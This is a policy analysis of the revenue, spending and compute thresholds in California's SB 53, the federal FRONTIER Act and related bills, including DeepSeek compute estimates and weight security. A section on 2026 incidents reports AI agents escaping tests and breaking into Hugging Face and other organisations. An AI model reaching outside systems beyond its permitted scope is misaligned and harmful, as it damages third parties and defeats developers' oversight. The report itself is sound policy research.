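The revenue line's more serious errors are the companies it wrongly exempts. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is expensive, so most of these companies are well-funded laboratories with low sales rather than ordinary startups. If the July findings were right that such developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars, a framework and someone to maintain it would be a small part of their budget. As computing gets cheaper, more companies with modest funds will pass the compute threshold while staying far below $500 million in revenue. The exemption will then come closer to its stated purpose of sparing small companies, but it will also apply to more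 frontier models.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a related worry, that companies might train just under the compute threshold or arrange their business to stay below the revenue line. The affiliate rule blocks the simplest workaround, which is to put the laboratory and its sales in separate companies under the same owner. Holding down sales is rarely worthwhile. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and each extra dollar of sales brings 20 cents in profit, a company gains by staying under the line only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $525 million. A company that doubles its annual revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month.

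Staying below the compute threshold is a more realistic strategy. A developer that planned to use slightly more than 10^26 operations can use 1% less and avoid both tiers, with hardly any loss of capability. This would not appeal to a developer that planned to use 3×10^26, because it would have to cut its compute by two-thirds.

### The case for a narrow law

Defenders value the revenue line because it keeps the law narrow. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The letter described the bill as governing systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", so Anthropic was endorsing duties it expected to bear itself. Lawfare similarly argues that the limit places responsibility on companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems.

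Anthropic's claim is probably true of AI companies in general, because most small ones never train a frontier model. The compute threshold already excludes those companies, so the revenue line affects only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. For them, low revenue is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless, which limits both Anthropic's claim and Lawfare's argument.

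Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the two thresholds give the law a clear scope for now, although the definition of a frontier model needs improvement. Revenue is easier to establish than danger, since a court can order a private company to produce its books. But before the revenue test matters, the state still has to show that the developer used more than 10^26 operations, which is harder to measure. The revenue test therefore adds a second fact to prove without making the first easier to prove.

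The revenue line reduces the number of companies the state has to watch, and Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies to only a handful. But so few models are above the compute threshold that applying the framework duty to every frontier developer would add little to the state's work. Reducing that work will be a stronger argument for the exemption if cheaper computing brings dozens of companies over the threshold, although the exemption will then also leave many more sets of weights without a security duty.

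### What compliance costs

Both sides of the debate over SB 53 made claims about cost but offered few figures. The trade groups told the committee that the bill "imposes significant costs" on responsible developers and called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive. The part of their letter that the committee reproduced gives no estimate of compliance costs. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow, which implies that compliance would cost those companies little extra. Anthropic gave no figure either, and its experience may not apply to a laboratory that has to build a safety programme from scratch.

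The fixed-cost argument for exempting small companies is weaker under SB 53 than it would have been under SB 1047. SB 1047 would have held small developers to a set standard of protection, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide what to promise in its framework. A small laboratory could promise the defences it can afford and keep to them. It would still have to pay to write the framework, review it each year and report on internal use, and for legal advice on how to avoid breaking its own commitments.

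An audit is harder to scale down for a small company than a framework is, because an outside firm has to learn how the company works whatever its size. A hypothetical $1 million audit in Illinois would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line and 2% for one with $50 million in revenue. The case for a size exemption is therefore stronger for the audit than for the framework. A state could require a framework from every frontier developer and an audit only from large ones, but Illinois applied the same threshold to both.

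### The yearly review of definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's coverage every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, in the state's register, lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. In August 2026 the entry showed no filed reports.

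The department could question the revenue line. The law's stated goal is for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers, and a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales is plainly well resourced. The department could therefore recommend a test based on funding or spending, but only the legislature can change the definitions. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definition by regulation, though not to bring in developers with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier. The September amendments removed that power as another concession to opponents.

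Which companies the rules should cover is still an open question in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists it among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

A panel of experts convened by Newsom proposed much broader changes on November 18, 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Read literally, this would end the exemption from security duties, but the announcement does not explain how the standards would treat a company below $500 million in revenue. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel would also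 shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors. Both proposals would make the law stricter than the version opponents secured in 2025. They remain recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills to carry them out until December 7.

In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its AI agents. Because OpenAI is one of the largest developers, the case will show little about how the lower tier works, whatever law the state relies on.

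Official evidence should begin to appear in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must start publishing yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymous and combine all developers, and the law does not require separate figures for large and small ones. A low number of reported incidents could mean that smaller developers are secure, that they have failed to report, or that thieves have taken weights without yet hurting anyone.

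## DeepSeek and the 2026 incidents: does risk follow company size?

The revenue threshold in the state laws rests on the assumption that companies with modest sales rarely build dangerous models. The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory linked to the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

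### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

DeepSeek's own paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), contains the figures needed to estimate the model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. They are split among many "experts", and only 37 billion are active for any one token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is

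6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 30 times below the American threshold of 10^26 and a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation, but the hardware sets an upper limit. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each of which can perform at most about 2×10^15 operations per second at the low precision DeepSeek used. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold.

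Both calculations depend on DeepSeek's own numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9×10^24 operations, using general formulas for how training compute grows with model size. Those formulas also start from DeepSeek's reported parameter count, so the match shows that the company's figures are consistent with each other but doesn't show that they are true.

DeepSeek-V3 is therefore not a frontier model under the state laws, and it would still be exempt if a legislature removed the $500 million revenue threshold. This makes DeepSeek better evidence against the compute threshold than against the revenue threshold, although critics of the revenue threshold often cite it.

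DeepSeek's later models are larger but also fall below the thresholds. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 9.7×10^24 operations, a tenth of the American threshold and just under the European one. The estimate excludes later training, in which DeepSeek built specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and then combined their skills in one model. That training could push the total past 10^25, but reaching 10^26 would take about nine times as much computing as the main run.

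DeepSeek's main training runs thus roughly tripled in size in about 16 months. At that pace, the company would not pass 10^26 until early 2029, though two models are too few for a reliable forecast. Better methods may also reduce the need for larger runs. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) performed about as well as the base version of V4-Pro while using at most 16 billion active parameters.

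### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a figure that became famous as the price of a leading model. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

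A calculation based on chip rental also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving customers. DeepSeek developed some of V3's reasoning skills by training it on outputs from one of its R1 models, whose development cost is presumably not in the total. Another company could not expect to build a comparable model for $5.6 million unless it already had DeepSeek's staff, methods and earlier models.

The omissions matter for some legal thresholds but not others. SB 1047 would have counted only the cost of the computing used to train the model, so the relevant number is the published figure, which is about one-eighteenth of the bill's $100 million threshold. A threshold based on a company's total AI spending would also count research and failed experiments. That would reflect DeepSeek's resources more accurately, but it still would not measure what the model can do.

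DeepSeek's size for legal purposes is also less clear than its reputation suggests. Under California's affiliate rule, High-Flyer's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold if the same owner controlled both companies.

### The California experts' advice

Bommasani and colleagues published their final report in June 2025, when DeepSeek's success was still recent. They used DeepSeek as their example when they concluded that generic company-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable".

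They advised starting from the purpose of the rule. If a legislature wants to encourage start-ups, they wrote, an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate. If it wants to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, it should sort models by their performance on tests of those abilities. If it is worried about large-scale disruption, it should look at how widely people use a model.

SB 53 has at least two of these purposes but applies a single revenue test to both paperwork and the security of model weights. A legislature following the experts' advice could split these duties, using revenue to determine who files quarterly summaries and capability to determine who must protect their weights.

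Bommasani and colleagues also rejected using a single measure for every rule. They pointed to the EU AI Act, which lets the regulator consider a model's test results, training data, energy use and number of users as well as its training compute. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold. They wanted a legislature to be able to replace its chosen measures later, not only update the numbers. They acknowledged that use can be hard to measure, because a developer that publishes its weights may not know how many people run the model.

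The proposal to use training compute as a first filter works only if the models of concern exceed its threshold. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, a regulator would never test DeepSeek-V3. Lowering it to 3×10^24 would include that model along with many harmless ones, so the regulator would need a quick and trustworthy capability test to exempt the harmless ones.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

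DeepSeek is one of several developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others include the Chinese laboratories Z.ai, maker of the GLM models, and Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi. Some of these developers are large, such as Alibaba. But the gap between open and closed models roughly shows how close developers outside the largest American companies come to the frontier.

That distance is a few months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. In May 2026 it estimated that they had trailed closed models by four months since January. The table shows some of Epoch AI's scores next to its estimates of training compute.

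| Model and developer | Release | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 21% | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | 33% | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (DeepSeek) | May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 4% | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 66% | 150 |
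| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 4% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 6% | 148 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly 1% of the training compute. Of these seven models, only Grok 4 is above the American threshold. GPT-5 is below it on this estimate, although OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the scores of Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 overlap. But Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if its compute estimate were five times too high, and would match Kimi K2.5's compute only if the estimate were more than 80 times too high.

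A general score is an indirect measure of danger, and developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

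The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one of these, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not the strongest of its time. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

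Open models look weaker on other tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index. The two institutes use different tests, so the results don't show that the gap has widened again, but they cast doubt on whether it has narrowed steadily. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

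The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. If so, some smaller developers are close behind the large ones partly because they train on the outputs of the large developers' models, and they would progress more slowly without those outputs. A law aimed at large developers could then affect small ones indirectly, for example by making it harder to collect a model's outputs in bulk.

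People also disagree about how impressive the early DeepSeek models were. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. On their account, DeepSeek was weak evidence in early 2025 that small developers' models are dangerous, and the evidence for that danger became stronger in the summer of 2026.

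### What the lag means for a size exemption

The lag limits how much a thief can gain by stealing an exempt developer's model, since a comparable one may be free to download. If the best open model is six months behind the frontier, a weakly guarded small developer adds to the risk from theft only when its closed model is less than six months behind. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a duty to secure them would matter only between training and release.

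DeepSeek shows that a small organisation can build a capable model, but it provides little evidence of how well small organisations protect model weights they keep secret. Weight security matters most at well-funded laboratories with low revenue and closed models near the frontier.

The danger with open models is misuse, which the security duties in the state laws hardly address. AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open models. The open models also cost less. One attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

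A model can also be dangerous without being at the frontier. GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Rules for open models would need different tools, such as testing before release, and would have to apply regardless of revenue. So far, the White House has instead adopted a voluntary framework that reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

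### The 2026 incidents

The incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 involved the largest companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, in July. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

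In these cases the danger came from a model escaping, but the weight-security duty mostly concerns intruders. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the Hugging Face breach by seeking new language on containing models.

The closest match among California's existing duties is the requirement to assess risk from internal use, which applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer can give a model the same tools and run the same kind of test without first assessing the risk.

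Developers of every size must report incidents, but many cases like these would not qualify. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even OpenAI may therefore not have to file a report under that heading if its model breaks into another company's computers but physically harms nobody.

The Hugging Face case also suggests that small developers' open models can help defenders as well as add to the danger. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They can both be right, because Hugging Face is a technology company with staff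 who could use an open model during an attack, and most potential victims are not.

### Irregular and the companies between the tiers

Irregular, a smaller company that tests the security of AI models, was involved in some of this testing. A firm like Irregular may run another company's most capable model, with reduced safeguards, before its public release. A mistake at the testing firm can let the model out, just as a mistake at the developer can.

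None of the three state laws would cover such a firm, whatever its revenue, because they apply to frontier developers and a testing firm only runs models that others have trained. The firm still has to obey general laws on computer crime and negligence, and its contract with the developer may set strict conditions, but it does not have to produce a framework, assessment or incident report of its own.

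The state laws apply to the testing firm only through its customer. In California, a large developer's framework must address the security of unreleased weights against external parties, which should include a contractor that holds a copy. That requirement helps little if the contractor works through a remote connection and never receives the weights. If the customer is a smaller frontier developer, the law doesn't require a framework. SB 53's whistleblower protection also excludes contractors, so it doesn't cover employees of the testing firm who notice a danger.

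To close this gap, a legislature would have to place some duties on whoever operates a frontier model in a risky test, as SB 1047 would have done for companies that ran large computing clusters. Lowering the revenue threshold would not be enough. The rule could be narrow, requiring operators to isolate the test environment and promptly notify the developer. It would still raise costs for small testing firms, which other laws rely on to check large developers' claims.

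### What the incident record can show

All the developers named in the known incidents are large, which seems to support rules that focus on large companies. The link between size and risk is probably partly real, because breaking into an outside system takes skill and the strongest cyber models belong to large developers. Kimi K3's results suggest that the best open models were still well behind those models in mid-2026.

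The rest of the pattern may reflect how much each company tests and discloses. Suppose a large developer runs 10,000 risky tests and has four incidents, while a small one runs 200 equally risky tests. At the same failure rate, the small developer would have 0.08 incidents on average, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that it is more careful.

Uneven disclosure skews the count further. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published reports on the Hugging Face breach. A small laboratory has fewer people to investigate an incident and faces less public pressure to explain it. To use invented figures, if five incidents occurred at small developers and each independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none did. The public record could therefore easily look the same whether small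 developers are safe or not.

Victims can't reliably trace an attack to the developer whose model carried it out. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A victim of a smaller developer's model might notice an intrusion and never learn where it came from.

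Any advantage small developers have from weaker models may also be short-lived. If open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, some should match the closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. But if open models do repeat them, developers far below both the compute and revenue thresholds will be running tests like those that went wrong at the largest companies.

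To find out whether risk depends on company size, a state would need to know how many risky tests developers of each size run and how often a model escapes, including escapes that hurt no one. California does not collect either figure from smaller developers.

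## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal bills: tiers by spending and revenue

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress in 2026, sorts developers by both revenue and spending, while the state laws use revenue alone. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan was still rewriting the bill in late November.

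### The three tiers

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on total dollar amounts over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
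| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

To enter a tier, a developer must meet both conditions in that tier's row. Averaged per year, the conditions for a large developer are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending. California's revenue threshold of $500 million in a single year is about 30 times as high.

The 36-month period moves forward on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing laboratory can change tier within weeks. Under California's calendar-year test, the same laboratory might not move up until January. Once the federal Act has been in force for a year, a laboratory that changes tier has 90 days to meet its new duties. The federal bill also uses totals, not yearly averages. A new laboratory that spends $1 billion in its first eight months meets the spending condition at once, and one that cuts its budget still meets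 it until the expensive months drop out of the period.

Spending counts when the company pays it or owes it, whatever its accounts show. If a company bought $900 million of chips for training and wrote off the cost evenly over five years, its accounts would show $180 million a year, but the full $900 million would count immediately under the bill. Answering customers' questions is not among the purposes the bill lists, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for customers would have to divide their cost between the two uses.

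Both totals include affiliates, which the July text defines as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", without the usual words about direct control. Read literally, the definition excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. A court might reject that reading because the result makes little sense, but a laboratory with no sales and a rich parent could argue for staying in the lowest tier.

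### What each tier adds

Higher tiers keep all the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Duties it adds | What it adds for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders | Report theft of weights or unauthorized access to them |
| Large | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; send summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months; register and pay a fee | Cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights in the framework |
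| Very large | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment | Have an outsider judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The duty to secure weights therefore begins with large developers. As in California, they must address the subject in their frameworks. But the bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. These must cover every subject on the bill's list, including weight security. The Under Secretary could set a minimum level of protection, such as a level on RAND's scale, or merely require each framework to discuss weight security. If there is a minimum level, exempting smaller developers gives up more security than it does under SB 53, where large developers choose their own level of protection.

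A developer in the lowest tier must report a theft of model weights but does not have to guard against one. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that doesn't monitor its systems may never learn that much, and would then not have to report the theft.

Enforcement in this tier is stronger than in California, because the federal bill allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The transparency report must include the results of risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, but a developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework and so may have no such results to publish. A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report, because the duty starts with deployment.

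Emergency orders give the government one direct way to improve security at a small laboratory. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can depend on whether the developer has "specified safeguards or security measures" in place, so the Secretary could bar a laboratory from using a model until it protected the model's weights. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates one can go to prison for up to ten years.

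This power is of limited use against poor security, though. The risk has to be present or impending, and badly guarded weights that nobody has yet tried to steal might not qualify. The Secretary would also need to know that the weights were badly guarded. Only large developers have to register, undergo audits and report on internal use, so the government would know least about smaller developers, which it could reach only by emergency order.

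Under the bill, a large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation must also decide whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough, and must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the organisation has seven more days to say whether that plan is adequate.

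Safeguards count as good enough only if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two companies could therefore guard their weights equally well, and only the one with the more useful model might pass. Assessments begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, must report each year on whether there are enough assessors.

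### Why a laboratory must meet both conditions

Because the bill joins its spending and revenue conditions with "and", a laboratory with $50 million or less in revenue over three years stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $20 billion. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a co-sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, as saying that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". This is a reason for the spending condition but does not explain the revenue condition, since a laboratory that has spent $1 billion is not a small innovator in Franklin's sense.

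The revenue figure is low enough that most companies with a product will exceed it. A laboratory that spends $1 billion stays under it only if it earns no more than five cents per dollar spent. Those that do are mostly laboratories that plan to do research for years before selling anything, and they are also likely to hold unreleased weights. Under the July text, such a laboratory would not have to publish a transparency report, write a framework or send summaries of its internal use. It would only have to report incidents and obey emergency orders.

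Two possible arguments for the revenue condition have little to do with theft. The first is that a company without sales can't pass its costs on to customers, but investors who supply billions of dollars for training can also supply a few million for guards. The second is that low revenue may mean few people use the model, which reduces the chance of misuse by customers.

The spending condition works better for companies outside AI. California's revenue test would put a large retailer with one frontier model in the upper tier, but the federal bill would do so only if the retailer also spent $1 billion on AI development. The drawback is that the federal bill also leaves an AI company in the lowest tier if it earns a great deal and spends little.

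### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

The direction matters most for compute, because a model below 10^26 operations creates no duties in any tier. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer could use 1.25×10^25 operations in 2029 to build a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 in 2026. That is an eighth of the threshold, so the developer would not even have to report a theft. The true rate is uncertain, but Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, given above, suggest that the gap between compute and ability can already be very wide.

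The bill does not solve this problem, although it requires the Under Secretary to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, and to take advances in algorithms and hardware into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power under the bill to cover models trained with 5×10^25 operations, even after concluding that they had become dangerous. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, describes the increases as calibrated "to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold can only remove developers from coverage.

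As with SB 1047's $100 million line, the choice is whether to raise or lower the dollar thresholds over time. Raising them would keep the middle tier for companies that are large relative to the industry. But the bill's stated purpose is to track danger, which is a reason to lower them as training gets cheaper.

There is a reasonable argument for letting the agency raise thresholds but not lower them. If it could lower them, it could extend its authority to companies that Congress chose to leave alone, and a startup planning a training run two years ahead couldn't be sure which rules would apply. But Congress could have allowed decreases with safeguards, such as a long notice period or a limit on the size of each decrease. The July text already gives companies 180 days' notice of an increase, and they would need notice of a decrease more.

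### The June discussion draft

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader discussion draft dated June 2. That draft used a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as the state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Utah legislators had also considered that figure for HB 286, a frontier AI bill that died in the state senate in 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

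A developer above $500 million would have needed a framework that covered weight security. A licensed organisation would have had to check whether the developer followed the framework and whether the framework was adequate. Smaller frontier developers would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks of feedback, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. The new tiers made the rules stricter for some companies and looser for others. A laboratory with annual revenue of $30 million and spending of $400 million had no framework duty under the June draft but has one under the July bill. A company with $1 billion a year in both would have had its safeguards judged for adequacy under the draft, but needs only a compliance audit under the bill because its $3 billion in revenue over three years falls short of the top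 tier.

The July bill also drops two of the June draft's provisions for weight security. One protected whistleblowers at AI companies, including independent contractors, whom California's law does not cover. The other told the GAO to study how developers protect model weights and whether that protection is sufficient. The July bill's only GAO study concerns the market for verification organisations. The sponsors built the bill from the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, so they may have meant to put the rest in other bills. Until they do, Congress would be setting size thresholds for security without requiring a study of how secure the companies above and below them are.

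### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different size test that June, in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover a developer that builds models using more than 10^25 operations and either has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

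Because the test joins spending and revenue with "or", it covers laboratories that spend heavily and sell nothing. It counts only revenue "from AI", which excludes a retailer with an experimental model. The FRONTIER Act excludes such a retailer through its spending condition.

The lower compute threshold mostly affects which models the rules cover, since the dollar conditions already exclude small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework applies to its frontier models, which start at 10^26 operations. If GPT-5 falls between the two thresholds, as Epoch AI's speculative estimate suggests, OpenAI could leave it out of a framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under Anthropic's proposal. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might escape it. The 2026 framework adds that dangerous models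 may need less compute over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. It would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

The security duties Anthropic proposes are also more specific than those in the FRONTIER Act. A covered developer would have to protect its weights, training systems and internal development processes against outsiders and its own staff, in proportion to the harm a theft could do. It would have to regularly test these defences with simulated attacks, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness it found and whether it had fixed them. Evaluators and other outside firms that get early or privileged access to a model would need matching protection. This would include testing companies such as Irregular, which the state laws do not cover.

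Anthropic's proposal has only one tier, and a developer below it would have no duties, not even the duty to report stolen weights. A laboratory that earns $400 million a year from AI and spends $900 million a year on research would be exempt. Over three years, the same laboratory would have $1.2 billion in revenue and $2.7 billion in spending, so the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer and require a framework and a yearly audit.

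Anthropic then drafted a bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the bill puts the June framework's ideas into legal form. The firm attributes the $500 million and $1 billion conditions to the framework and does not say whether the bill repeats them. The bill seems likely to do so, because its duties fall on "covered developers", the framework's own term, but accounts of the draft do not confirm this.

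Safety advocates focused on other parts of the draft. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue the order directly. Outside evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told reporters that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the cheapest, least demanding checks. If he is right, extending outside review to more companies would do little for security because the reviews would be weak.

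### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to maintain a technical means of shutting down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

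Under the Kill Switch Act's size test, a system would have to cost more than $100 million in computing to train and bring in $500 million in revenue. California used the first figure in SB 1047, and the second resembles the revenue threshold in SB 53, but the Kill Switch Act would require the same system to meet both.

The earnings condition fits a shutdown duty badly. A new model has earned nothing when its developer finishes training it, and a model that only staff use may never earn anything directly. If the duty applies only after a system has earned $500 million, a developer could run tests like those behind the 2026 incidents on a new model before it had to be able to shut the model down. Many developers would build a shutdown system anyway to protect themselves, but the same is true of most security measures in these bills.

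### Two hypothetical laboratories

Two invented companies, both with models above 10^26 operations, show how much the choice of test matters. Laboratory A spends $1.5 billion a year on AI development and has earned $20 million in total over three years. Laboratory B spends $130 million a year on AI development and earns $600 million a year from AI.

| Proposal | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
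| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lowest tier, because revenue is too low | Lowest tier, because spending is too low |
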